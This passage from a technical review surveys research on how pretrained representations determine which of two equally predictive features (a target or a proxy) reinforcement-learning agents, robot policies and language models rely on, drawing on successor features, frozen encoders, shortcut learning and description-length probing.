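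Larger grids gave similar results. Lehnert and Littman had agents compress the 100 squares of a maze into 50 features and reuse them unchanged in a maze with different barriers and goals. The reward-predictive features grouped neighbouring squares, and agents using them found a near-optimal route from less data than an agent that learned the new maze square by square. The competing features only predicted the value of the best actions in the first maze. They tended to merge squares that were equally far from a goal, including some in different corners, and agents using them almost never found a good route in the second maze. Failed runs were still going after 5,000 steps, while a good route took at most 22. These agents had lost the ability to navigate, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing another goal.

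Reward-predictive features can leave out details that don't affect reward, as an experiment with a combination lock shows. The lock had three dials with five positions each, and the right-hand dial was broken and spun at random. Agents earned a reward when the other two dials both showed 4. A reward-predictive representation learned to ignore the broken dial, which reduced 125 states to 25. The researchers then changed the winning combination and reversed the direction of one dial. Agents with this representation learned the new lock almost as fast as agents whose designers had told them which dial to ignore.

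In another test, the middle dial was the broken one and the right-hand dial mattered. Agents with the old representation did worse than agents with none, because that representation had discarded the position of the right-hand dial, which was useless for the first reward. The fixed-outcome reading is correct here, because the agents could not change the representation and so no amount of training on the new reward could teach them to use that dial. An agent that could still change its features would not be stuck this way.

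The same thing could happen to the coin. In levels where the coin is always at the end, the distance to the wall is enough to predict every reward under any sequence of actions. A reward-predictive representation would encode the agent's position, but it would not have to encode the coin separately.

The lock and the grids had few enough states to list them all. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) extended the method to images. Its algorithm starts with all situations in one group and splits them by the next reward. It then computes successor features for these groups, splits any group whose members lead to different futures, and repeats until nothing changes. A network learns to assign new images to the final groups, which sped up learning in visual control tasks. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021)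 used a simpler procedure. It trained a network on data from random exploration to predict how soon a reward would arrive, then gave the network's middle layers to a new agent as features. This also sped up learning in games with a single goal. If a coin and a wall always occurred together, neither procedure would separate them, because both learn from the ambiguous reward.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

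Of the four rules that fit the original CoinRun rewards, a weighted sum of the two features can express only "coin" and "wall". "Either one" would need both weights to be 1 but their sum to be 1, and "only the two together" would need both weights to be 0 but their sum to be 1. Successor features therefore rule out these last two goals before any reward arrives, because they represent every reward as a weighted sum of the features.

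Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, removed this restriction. Their agent does not add up the features it expects. It predicts how often each *combination* of features will occur, again with a discount, which they write as ξ(s, a, φ). The value of an action is then the sum over all combinations of

R(φ) × ξ(s, a, φ)

where R can be any function of the features. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. They proved that the learning method converges and that choosing among stored policies still comes with a guarantee. It also did better than ordinary successor features in their experiments, even when the rewards were weighted sums.

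In the level with the coin 2 steps away and the wall 5, this agent would expect "coin without wall" with weight 0.81 under the coin policy and "wall without coin" with weight 0.59 under the other policy. Under the rule "either one", it goes to the coin, because the coin is nearer. Under the rule "only the two together", both policies have zero value, so it has no reason to choose either. A more expressive representation thus leaves more goals possible, and the ambiguous training reward does not narrow them down. The agent would need a further bias to choose among the four goals.

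### Pretraining without any reward

In most of these experiments, the agent learned its stored policies from earlier rewards. In reward-free pretraining, the agent first learns how to reach many different kinds of situation without a reward, and someone specifies one afterwards. A well-known method is the *forward-backward representation* of Touati and Ollivier, which Reinke and Alameda-Pineda describe as related to their own. It uses two networks and a list of numbers, z, that represents a task. The forward network F summarizes where taking action a in situation s will lead if the agent then follows the policy for z, and the backward network B summarizes each situation s′ the agent might reach. Training makes F(s, a, z)·B(s′) match the discounted frequency of reaching s′, relative to how common s′ is in the pretraining data.

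Once a reward is given, the agent sets

z = average of r(s′) × B(s′)

over examples from the pretraining data. The value of an action is then F(s, a, z)·z, by the same rearrangement that produced ψ·w, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Neither network changes in response to the reward, so the method is called *zero-shot*.

For such an agent, the pretrained features and the reward examples together determine the goal, and no later learning can change it. If all the rewarded examples show a coin at the wall, z is the average of B over those scenes. Whether the agent then heads for a lone coin or a bare wall depends on how pretraining represented each.

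A contrary example, such as a wall with no coin and no reward, adds zero to the sum used to compute z. Including such examples in an average over ambiguous training levels makes z shorter but doesn't change its direction, so the balance between coin and wall stays the same. The formula assumes that examples come from the pretraining data, where scenes with a bare wall would already have influenced B. For contrary examples from elsewhere to affect the balance, the designer would have to fit z by regression or attach a penalty to the bare wall.

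A developer could check for this problem before the agent acts by computing z from the ambiguous examples and comparing the resulting action values in a few levels where the coin and the wall are apart.

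## Frozen pretrained encoders in robot control

Robot designers often freeze a pretrained image encoder and train only a policy on top of it. The reward can then change how the robot uses the features but not the features themselves. This makes it fairly easy to test whether measurements of an encoder before reward training predict how well a policy will cope with new conditions.

### One finger, one cube and twelve colours

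In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) ran such a test with a three-jointed robot finger and a cube on a bowl-shaped stage. The finger has to reach the cube in one task and push it to a given place in the other.

The encoders were *variational autoencoders*, which compress an image into a few numbers, ten in this case, from which a second network is trained to reconstruct the image. Seven factors varied in the pretraining images: the three joint angles and the cube's colour, rotation and position in two directions. The researchers trained 240 encoders with different settings and random seeds, then froze them. They trained 20 reaching policies on each encoder, and 10 pushing policies on each of 96 encoders. They repeated the policy training with a penalty that encourages a policy to ignore inputs it doesn't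 need, for a total of 11,520 policies. Every policy also received the joint angles directly, so it needed only the cube's position and rotation from the encoder.

The cube came in 12 colours. The encoders were pretrained on eight of them, and the policies were trained with reward on four of those eight. Four colours were therefore new only to the policy (a *policy shift*), and four were new to both the policy and the encoder (an *encoder shift*). Replacing the cube with a sphere, or the simulation with a real robot, is also an encoder shift.

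*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2023) explains why the difference matters. Under a policy shift the encoder still represents the scene accurately, so any failure comes from the policy, but under an encoder shift the representation may be wrong. For example, when an encoder received an image of a cube in an unseen colour, the reconstructed cube had a familiar colour and very often the wrong rotation.

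### Which measurements predicted reward

Under a policy shift, several simple measurements of the encoder helped to predict reward. Policies for the reaching task did better if their encoder allowed more accurate redrawing, or if a small network could more accurately read the cube's position and rotation from the ten numbers. The rank correlations were roughly 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 would mean that the measurement ranked the policies perfectly. Under an encoder shift, neither these measurements nor the reward a policy had earned in training helped much to predict reward.

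A test of the same shift that needed little compute predicted reward much better. The researchers trained small networks to predict the seven factors from an encoder's output, using only the four colours from policy training, and then tested them on images from the new conditions. They measured accuracy on every factor except colour. For encoder shifts in simulation, the rank correlation between this accuracy and reward was between about 0.8 and 0.9.

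The rehearsal works because it includes the encoder's mistakes. An encoder that is accurate on familiar colours may still misjudge the rotation of a yellow cube, which a test on familiar colours can't detect. The small networks also had the same design as the policy networks, and most of the correlation came from the cube's position and rotation, which the policy could learn only from the encoder. Learning to reach the cube took about 1,000 times as much computation as learning to predict the factors, so the rehearsal could save a developer a lot of work. But it requires labelled images from similar new conditions, so the developer has to know roughly what will change.

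*Disentangled* encoders, which store each factor in a separate number, had no special advantage, although in principle a policy could ignore the number for colour and so work with any colour. Disentanglement did correlate weakly with reward under a policy shift, but disentangled encoders also tend to be more informative, meaning that a small network can read the factors from them more accurately. When Träuble and colleagues subtracted the reward predicted from each encoder's informativeness, the correlation disappeared. The penalty on unneeded inputs, which should have made disentanglement easier to exploit, improved results under both shifts, but the improvement had no clear link to disentanglement. A policy network with several layers can probably separate mixed factors itself, so what mattered was whether it could read the cube's position and rotation from the encoder's output.

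### The sphere and the real robot

The only object in the encoders' training data was a cube, but the policies also worked well with a sphere. When the sphere had one of the policy's training colours, all 960 policies tested came within 5 cm of it on average, and they covered about 95% of the possible distance. With colours that were in the encoder's training data but not the policy's, more than 98.5% of the policies came that close. With colours that were in neither, almost 70% did.

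The researchers then ran 960 policies on the real robot without further training, using a red cube. Many did well, and rehearsal scores from real images predicted which ones. Adding random noise to the pretraining images also helped. For a harder test with green and blue cubes, they selected 50 policies whose encoders had high rehearsal scores, and about 80% of these came within 5 cm of the cube. An unselected group would probably have done worse.

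These experiments measured whether a skill still worked in new conditions, not which goal the policy had learned. "Reach the cube" and "reach whatever is on the stage" earned the same reward in training, and the sphere was alone on the stage, so reaching it doesn't show which goal the policy had learned. If the designers had wanted the finger to touch only cubes, the 95% would be a failure rate. Colour could not serve as a proxy either, because it varied at random, independently of the reward. A test of goals would need two objects, such as a red sphere and a blue cube, after training with red cubes only. The encoders would also need to be pretrained on different shapes.

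Reward training can't correct a frozen encoder's errors, such as a wrong estimate of the cube's rotation, so the policy depends on the encoder's quality. A close relationship between encoder quality and reward is therefore partly a result of the design, and it could be weaker in a system that keeps training its encoder.

### Pretrained encoders and encoders trained from scratch

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug et al., 2024) compared frozen pretrained encoders with encoders trained from scratch along with the agent. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict the outcomes and rewards of its actions, and uses these predictions to plan or to train its policy. The researchers tested two such methods on up to ten control tasks. The pretrained encoders included CLIP, which learned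 from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

The encoders trained from scratch usually learned at least as fast as the pretrained ones, and on average they did better with unseen colours, sizes and objects. Even encoders pretrained on images from the tasks themselves did worse than those trained from scratch. In one task the researchers analysed closely, agents with pretrained encoders predicted future situations about as well as agents with encoders trained from scratch, but were worse at predicting rewards. Errors in predicting reward correlated with poor performance (r = −0.66), while errors in predicting situations did so only weakly (r = −0.22). The researchers suggest that general-purpose pretraining can leave out information that matters for the reward.

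Their agents had trained on 80% of the possible variations and were tested on the other 20%, so they had already learned to cope with changes of the same type. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) got a similar result with mild changes but the opposite result when they changed something that had stayed constant in training. In a task where a robot arm picks up objects, they replaced the light wooden table with a darker one, and the agent with an encoder trained from scratch did worse than one acting at random. An agent using DINOv2 with only the last quarter of its layers trainable lost 28% of its score. In a driving task, fog, rain and darkness reduced the score of the agent trained from scratch by up to 87%, compared with 33% for an agent with a frozen DINOv2.

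Agents that fine-tuned the whole pretrained encoder also failed on the dark table and in the worst weather. Their encoders had become much worse at classifying ordinary photographs, which suggests that reward training had overwritten what the encoders learned in pretraining. These agents and those trained from scratch tended to point the camera away from the dark table. Jones and colleagues suspect that the fully fine-tuned agents relied on details of the old table's texture. There were only three runs per configuration. Scores below random also look more like the result of a lost skill than of a different goal.

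The benefit of pretraining also depends on the learning algorithm. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared various initial encoders that reward training could change. With EXPO, an algorithm that reuses old experience, DINOv2 and an encoder trained to imitate demonstrations did no better on average than random initial weights. With PPO, the average success rate on three tasks was 86.4% from random weights, 90.6% with DINOv2 and 94.0% with the imitation encoder. Much of that difference came from one task in which the runs from random weights varied widely.

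Hung and colleagues also found that a critic trained on successful demonstrations could use the position of the robot's arm as a proxy for task progress, because the arm and the objects always moved together. They replaced either the arm readings or the image with those from another moment and measured how far the critic's estimate moved towards the value at that moment. With one standard method, it moved 90% of the way for the arm readings and 9% for the image. They then added a training objective that required the critic to score demonstrated actions above others, a ranking that depends on where the objects are. The figures became 35% for the arm readings and 53% for the image, and encoders pretrained this way gave the best average results with both algorithms.

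### Vision-language-action models

Many recent robot controllers are *vision-language-action models*, which are networks pretrained on images and text and then trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the studies below, they learn by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards, so the results apply to reward training only by analogy.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, 2025) probed models before and after this training and found that it can damage pretrained features. But freezing everything isn't a solution. *MAPS* (2025) reports that freezing the vision encoder generally helped one family of models, while freezing the language network reduced success on one benchmark to nearly zero. How well an encoder works also depends on the rest of the system. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) tested different vision encoders in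 a small and a large model, and found that the best encoder in one was not reliably the best in the other.

A few experiments with these models do test which of two cues a model follows. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same demonstrations of two tasks, where each task's instruction always appeared with its own irrelevant visual cue. In one simulated test, the cue was the camera's viewpoint. In another, the background was brown when the robot had to place a block on the left and white when it had to place it on the right. The researchers then paired each instruction with the other task's cue.

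| Model | Viewpoint: attempted the cued task | Viewpoint: completed the instructed task | Background: attempted the cued task | Background: completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| SmolVLA without action pretraining | 17% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The two versions of SmolVLA share the same pretrained vision-language network, but only one version's movement-producing part had already trained on other robot tasks. In the background test, this difference changed how often the model attempted the cued task from 0% to 100%. The instruction and the background had agreed in every demonstration, so this supports the tie-breaker reading. But the earlier robot training also taught the model to act on instructions, so, as with Brown and Young's agents, the result doesn't isolate the effect of better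 features.

SmolVLA also rarely completed the instructed task when the cue was wrong, although it succeeded 98% of the time when the background matched. The 17% in the table is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points across runs.

Despite extensive pretraining on robot data, π0 learned a shortcut during fine-tuning, which a change to the fine-tuning data prevented. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0 on a real robot with two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. The model tended to go for the object that matched the viewpoint, whatever the instruction. They then added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints. When the instruction and the viewpoint indicated different objects, success rose from 20% to 75%, and the model stopped following the viewpoint. Pretraining therefore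 did not fix the outcome for this model and this proxy. The experiment used only one pretrained model, so it can't show whether different pretraining would change how much extra data is needed.

Gerigk and colleagues reduced reliance on the cue without new demonstrations. During training, they kept altering the visual features to make the task hard to identify from them, which made the instruction the more dependable signal. In the viewpoint test, π0 had attempted the cued task 99% of the time. After this training it never did, and it completed the instructed task 48% of the time. The models still represented the cue, since probes trained afterwards could identify the task from the visual features.

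They also looked for internal signs of whether a model would follow the instruction or the cue. When the two were mismatched, they measured whether the model's internal state just before it chose a movement was closer to its usual state for that instruction or for that cue. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, this measure closely tracked how often the model followed the cue (a rank correlation of 0.83). It can be used to detect a shortcut without running the robot, but only after the model has learned the shortcut.

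A related measurement comes closer to predicting whether a model will follow the cue. It compares how much the model's internal state changes when the instruction changes with how much it changes when the cue changes. At the start of training on the demonstrations, the instruction already had a comparatively large influence in SmolVLA, and SmolVLA later ignored the cue. Earlier robot training had also increased the instruction's influence in π0, but π0 still followed the cue almost every time.

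## Probing a pretrained model to predict which feature later training will use

Research on language models comes closest to testing whether measurements of a pretrained model can predict which feature it will later rely on. Researchers measure how easily the model learns to detect a target feature and a proxy, train it on data that doesn't distinguish them, and then test it on cases where they differ.

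### Counting bits

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how easily a model learns a feature, because a large network can learn to detect most simple features almost perfectly with enough labelled examples. A feature that takes ten examples to learn and one that takes thousands may both reach 99% accuracy. *Description length* also accounts for how many examples the model needed.

Suppose two people have the same list of sentences, but only one of them knows which sentences contain the feature. She wants to send the other a yes-or-no label for each sentence, using as few bits as possible. At first neither can predict the labels, so each label costs one bit. After the first block of labels, both train the same classifier on it, and she then needs to send only enough to correct the classifier's predictions for the next block. They retrain after every block. A label to which the classifier gave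 probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

L = Σ −log₂ p(label, given all labels in earlier blocks)

If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 99% after the first 10 of 1,000 sentences, the total is 10 + 990 × 0.0145, or about 24 bits. If it takes 500 sentences to reach 99%, the total is about 507 bits, although its final accuracy is the same.

Lovering and colleagues tried this measure on an artificial task before turning to language. A small network had to classify sequences of ten numbers, each drawn from a set of 50,000. The proxy was the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to describe. The target was one of four features.

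| Target feature | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 176 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 398 |

The last two figures look too large, because sending all 200,000 labels at one bit each would take only 200 kilobits. The classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and made confident mistakes, which need many bits to correct. For example, if a classifier gave the correct label a probability of 1%, that label needs 6.6 bits. The highest figures therefore reflect overconfidence as well as the difficulty of the feature. Measuring the targets a second way raised the last figure to 607 kilobits but did not change the ranking.

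The researchers then trained the network on 200,000 sequences that contained both features or neither, replacing up to half of them with contrary evidence. When the target was the presence of a 1, replacing 0.1% of the sequences was enough for the network to classify every kind of case correctly. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network still made errors after a large share had been replaced.

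This network started from random weights, so pretraining did not affect the result. A recurrent network reads a sequence one number at a time and has to store the first number until it reaches the last, which probably makes a match between the two hard to learn. Description length can predict which feature a network will use even when the difference between features comes entirely from the network's design and the task.

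### Twenty pairs of grammatical features

For their main study, Lovering and colleagues trained language models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The targets were three rules of English. The first two were that a verb must agree with its subject, and that words such as "ever" need a negation or something similar before them ("no girl ever played", but not "a girl ever played"). The third concerned gaps, such as the missing object in "I know what you recognized". The proxies were simpler properties, including the sentence's length, its tense, whether it contained particular words and whether its nouns were singular. Variations on these gave 20 target-proxy pairs.

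Each pair had 2,000 training sentences, and the researchers replaced between 0.1% and 50% of them with contrary evidence. They recorded the lowest share at which a model's test score rose above 0.99 out of 1 and compared it with *relative extractability*, the description length of the proxy divided by that of the target. A value above 1 means the target is easier to learn than the proxy.

Relative extractability varied widely across the pairs. In one task about gaps, BERT needed 28 bits for the length of the sentence and 443 for the grammatical rule, a ratio of about 0.06. In another, it needed 3,421 bits to detect whether the nouns were singular and 299 for the rule, a ratio of about 11. Models often learned the target without any contrary evidence when it was easier to extract than the proxy, but they needed a lot of contrary evidence when it was much harder.

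The rank correlations below are negative because an easier target goes with a lower threshold. The first column uses the ratio of the two description lengths, and the other columns use the description length of one feature.

| Model | Ratio | Proxy only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

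For three of the four models, the difficulty of the proxy predicted the threshold almost as well as the ratio did. This may be because the proxies varied more in difficulty than the targets. For BERT, the proxies ranged from 12 to 3,421 bits and the targets from 93 to 443. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models keep relying on an easy proxy than that they quickly adopt an easy target.

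BERT and T5 could learn every target almost perfectly when no proxy was available, so they didn't fail because they couldn't detect the target. T5 needed more contrary evidence than the other three models, but the researchers suspect the output layer they added for the task caused this. When they repeated the analysis with a simpler measure, based on how quickly the error falls during training, the correlation became stronger for T5 (−0.81) and weaker for BERT (−0.64). The general pattern seems reliable, but the differences between models may not be meaningful.

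These results support the tie-breaker reading, because some models used the target feature when nothing in the training data favoured it. They also fit the threshold reading. However, all the models were trained on labelled examples rather than with a reward signal.

### The same test with a reward

Cruz and colleagues repeated the test with reinforcement learning. GPT-2 tends to continue film reviews positively, so they started from a version that earlier training on reviews had made more balanced. The model received the first 16 tokens (words or parts of words) of a review, with a short marker added at the front, and wrote the next 48. A separate classifier scored the text, and positive text earned a high reward only if the target was in the prompt. They trained the model with PPO, the algorithm Langosco and colleagues also used.

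The researchers measured extractability before reward training. They then looked for the share of contrary evidence at which the model earned a high reward on prompts with only the proxy.

| Target | Proxy | Relative extractability | Contrary evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
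| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, second | Number sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, first | Number sign | 1.58 | None |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The order matches the prediction exactly. When the training data contained no contrary evidence, the reward on prompts that separated the two features also rose with relative extractability. So when both features fit the training data equally well, extractability seems to influence which one the model uses in reward training much as it does in training on labelled examples.

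The evidence about thresholds is weaker. The researchers chose counting spaces as a feature that GPT-2 could hardly extract. When half of the prompts were contrary evidence, the model began to do badly on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Only a quarter of the training prompts then called for positive text, so a model that always wrote negative text would be right three-quarters of the time. The model's high reward on proxy-only prompts therefore doesn't show that it had learned to count spaces.

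That leaves two tasks with a measurable threshold above zero, the rating and "film". Their relative extractabilities were 0.57 and 0.65, and each varied by about 0.05 across repeated measurements. The gap is so small that something other than extractability could explain why the rating needed five times as much contrary evidence.

Results on target-only prompts varied by task. With the rating, more contrary evidence led to more reward on these prompts. The rating always appeared in the same place in the prompt, which may have made it easier to single out. With the dash, the model did well from the start. In most of the other tasks, contrary evidence did not reliably help.

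Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the trained model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature. They argue that a developer would not use such a model. This is reasonable for studying what successful models learn, but the correlations apply only to the runs they kept. The paper doesn't report how many runs were discarded. If hard targets caused more of the failures, the remaining runs on those tasks would be an unrepresentative sample.

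Results were similar for a larger GPT-2 and for a task about toxic text, although Cruz and colleagues used the smaller model's description lengths for the larger one. They also trained a small network from random weights to write rising or falling sequences of digits. When the target and the proxy were equally easy to detect, the network earned over 90% of the possible reward with 10% contrary evidence. Lovering and colleagues' network needed only 0.1% contrary evidence in a similar task with labels. Reward training may not explain the whole gap, because the networks and data also differed. But Cruz and colleagues also think it is less likely to find the best policy.

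### What the measurement includes

Unlike most researchers who use probes, Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model when measuring description length. Their measurements therefore reflect the architecture and training method as well as pretraining.

One way to test whether a result comes from pretraining is to repeat the measurement on a network with the same architecture but random weights. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes such a control for two image classifiers. Its method measures how much a small set of added weights has to change before the network fits a batch of images. Trained networks needed less change for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones or random noise. This difference disappeared in the untrained networks, so it must have come from training. A similar comparison of BERT with a randomly initialized copy would show how much of its preference for a target or a proxy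 comes from pretraining.

A second complication is that natural sentences with the target but not the proxy are often hard to construct, so Lovering and colleagues measured the target's description length by training the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the proxy. The model has to learn the same distinction from contrary evidence, so the measurement is partly a small version of the later training, like the test that worked best for Träuble and colleagues' robot encoders. This makes it more useful as a forecast but weaker as evidence that the representation was the cause.

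A third factor, such as how often each feature appears in the pretraining text, might make a feature both quick to learn and likely to dominate. To test for causation, Lovering and colleagues suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes one feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model needs less contrary evidence to use that feature.

### Detecting a feature and preferring it

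Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, and added the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned the models on 20 ambiguous tasks, in which a grammatical feature and a superficial one predicted the label equally well. For instance, the main verb might end in "-ing" in exactly the sentences that contained the word "the".

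First, they checked that the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that predicted the label. The models could learn nearly every feature, even after little pretraining. The exceptions were two of the four grammatical features, which models with less than 100 million words of pretraining learned poorly. The tests used new sentence patterns and, where vocabulary mattered, new words, so the models could not pass by memorizing the training sentences.

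Yet when both features predicted the label, all the models with up to a billion words of pretraining tended to rely on the superficial one. Only the public RoBERTa often relied on the grammatical feature. The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the training examples with ones that favoured the grammatical feature.

| Pretraining text | Share of such examples at which the grammatical feature took over |
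|---|---|
| 1 million words | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Often none needed |

This is some of the best evidence for the threshold reading, because the tasks and the fine-tuning stayed the same while the pretraining changed. The comparison is imperfect, since the researchers tried smaller networks for the smaller pretraining sets and the public model had also trained on other kinds of text. The added examples included both target-only and proxy-only cases, so they were more informative than the contrary evidence in the Lovering and Cruz studies.

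Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammatical features early in pretraining but come to prefer them only much later. A probe that checks whether a feature is present would therefore have made the wrong prediction for most of their models. Description length might have predicted better, because it can keep falling as a model becomes faster at learning to detect a feature, even if the model already detects it perfectly after enough training. Warstadt and colleagues measured only final performance, so their results can't show whether the features were still becoming easier to extract as the preference developed.

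One of their findings fits the extractability account less well. Most of their models followed the grammatical feature rather than sentence length, even without examples that separated the two. But length was among the easiest proxies to extract for both BERT and RoBERTa in Lovering and colleagues' tasks about gaps. The two studies used different sentences and grammatical features, so this is not a direct contradiction, but it suggests that a model can fail to use a feature that is easy to detect.

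### When a model encodes a proxy but stops following it

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) examines whether training that discourages a model from using a known shortcut also removes the shortcut from the model's representation. In the methods studied, a second, weaker model learns the shortcut, and the main model's training then concentrates on examples that the weaker one gets wrong. This makes the main model follow the shortcut less often.

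Models tend to assume that a sentence implies any second sentence made up of consecutive words from the first. On test pairs where this shortcut gave the wrong answer, an ordinary fine-tuned BERT was right 6.5% of the time, compared with 57.6% with the most effective method. But a linear probe could detect the shortcut more easily in the improved model. The probe's *compression*, the number of bits needed without any prediction divided by the description length, rose from 3.2 to 4.7. With one of the methods, discouraging the shortcut more strongly made it easier to detect.

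Across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, six of seven correlations between robustness and compression were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. The seventh, for negative words in one dataset, was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models. Other exceptions included two methods that made models more robust on another dataset without making the shortcut easier to read.

The general pattern may arise because a model has to detect a shortcut to know when not to use it. Words such as "not" also matter to the meaning of a sentence, so a better model might represent them more clearly. Mendelson and Belinkov compared models after fine-tuning, so their results don't directly refute forecasts made before it.

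In their baselines, compression for the related word-overlap shortcut was 1.4 in a BERT with random weights and 1.9 in the pretrained one. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.2. Part of what a probe finds therefore comes from the architecture, and a large part may appear only during fine-tuning. A forecast based on the pretrained features would have to account for that change.

### Better probes

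A probe may succeed by learning the task itself while finding little in the representation. Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 comparing each probe with one trained on a *control task*, which has arbitrary labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first one's success is weak evidence about the model.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* offers a more general solution. It notes that some earlier studies had found random representations to be as good as trained ones, and that results often depended on which kind of probe the researchers chose. It proposes scoring a representation R together with a probe design P by the *Bayesian evidence*, the probability they give to the whole set of labels before the probe has learned any of them:

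evidence = ∫ p(labels | probe weights, R) · p(probe weights | P) d(probe weights)

A probe gives the labels a low probability if it is too simple to fit them, or so flexible that it could have fitted many other sets of labels just as well. The researcher tries many probe designs and keeps the best score for each representation.

This is closely related to description length. The probability of all the labels is the product of the probability of each one given those before it. Taking −log₂ turns that product into a sum, the number of bits needed to send the labels one at a time. But the Bayesian version averages over all settings of the probe's weights, while the earlier method trains a single classifier on each block. Averaging guards against the overconfidence that inflated Lovering and colleagues' highest figures.

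In tests on 28 tasks, random representations never scored higher than pretrained ones. On some grammatical tasks, the older system fastText, which gives each word the same representation in every context, did better than BERT. The best kind of probe varied from task to task. These methods give a more reliable comparison of how well two representations support a task. They don't show that a model will use a feature when another one predicts the label just as well.

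### Predictions from frozen features

Two other studies left the pretrained model unchanged while they measured it. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022), Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz used 25 models, most of which they had damaged by training on scrambled text. They probed each layer for seven grammatical and semantic properties and used the results to predict the model's accuracy after fine-tuning. Predictions from only three probe results had errors 42% to 81% smaller than predictions from random numbers. But they chose the best three results for each task after trying all of the more than 95,000 combinations that 12 layers and seven properties allow, and with so few models, some would do well by chance. They also predicted how well a model would perform, not which feature it would use.

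Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, address more directly which features training builds on. They start with a fact that a model has already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and give each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tune the model to connect some places with their labels, without mentioning continents. If it learns that Paris goes with "crab", it might give the same label to Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data.

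Before fine-tuning, a linear probe was trained to predict the original answers from the model's internal features, which were first reduced to 16 numbers to limit how much the probe could memorize. The experiment covered 70 kinds of fact in 11 models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with how well the new labels generalized to unseen cases, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.92.

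The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. The probe's correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for that ability, for the number of answers and examples, and for how often the subjects appear in ordinary text. Repeating the experiment with other labels and random seeds hardly changed the probe's correlation.

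The models' mistakes also tended to match the probe's top answers more often than chance. If a model gave Munich the label for Asia, for example, the researchers checked whether Asia was among the probe's top three answers for Munich. The probe's top three included the model's wrong answer in 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors at random. For the pretrained model's own top answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

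So a linear probe on an unchanged model can predict how later training will generalize, even in fairly large and recent models. However, only one known fact explained the labels in each task. Researchers could add a second using the study's set of 300 towns, which includes facts such as each town's official language and band of latitude. They could train a model only on towns where language and latitude predict the same label, then test it on towns where they predict different ones. If the model usually relied on whichever fact the probe had read more easily before training, this would be much stronger evidence that existing features determine which of two equally predictive facts a model learns to use.

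### Asking the model instead of probing it

Researchers can also look for a model's preferences in its behaviour. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) put 16 ambiguous examples into the prompt of GPT-3, a much larger model than BERT. In one test, the positive reviews were all about films and the negative ones all about restaurants. They asked the model to label a positive restaurant review, or another review whose sentiment and topic pointed to different labels. This takes far less work than fine-tuning and doesn't change the model's weights.

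GPT-3 was much more likely to use sentiment than the other features in the reviews. When it had to judge whether one sentence implied another, the original version tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words. A later version, further trained to follow instructions, relied on the meaning. The two versions also differed in their pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction training.

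Strong preferences were hard to change. Without intervention, the later version followed the less usual feature in 30.5% of test cases on average. Adding prompt examples that clearly favoured that feature raised this to only about 52%. Explaining the rule after each example raised it to about 64%. Si and colleagues did not train the models further, so it remains unclear whether these preferences would predict what a model learns from a reward.

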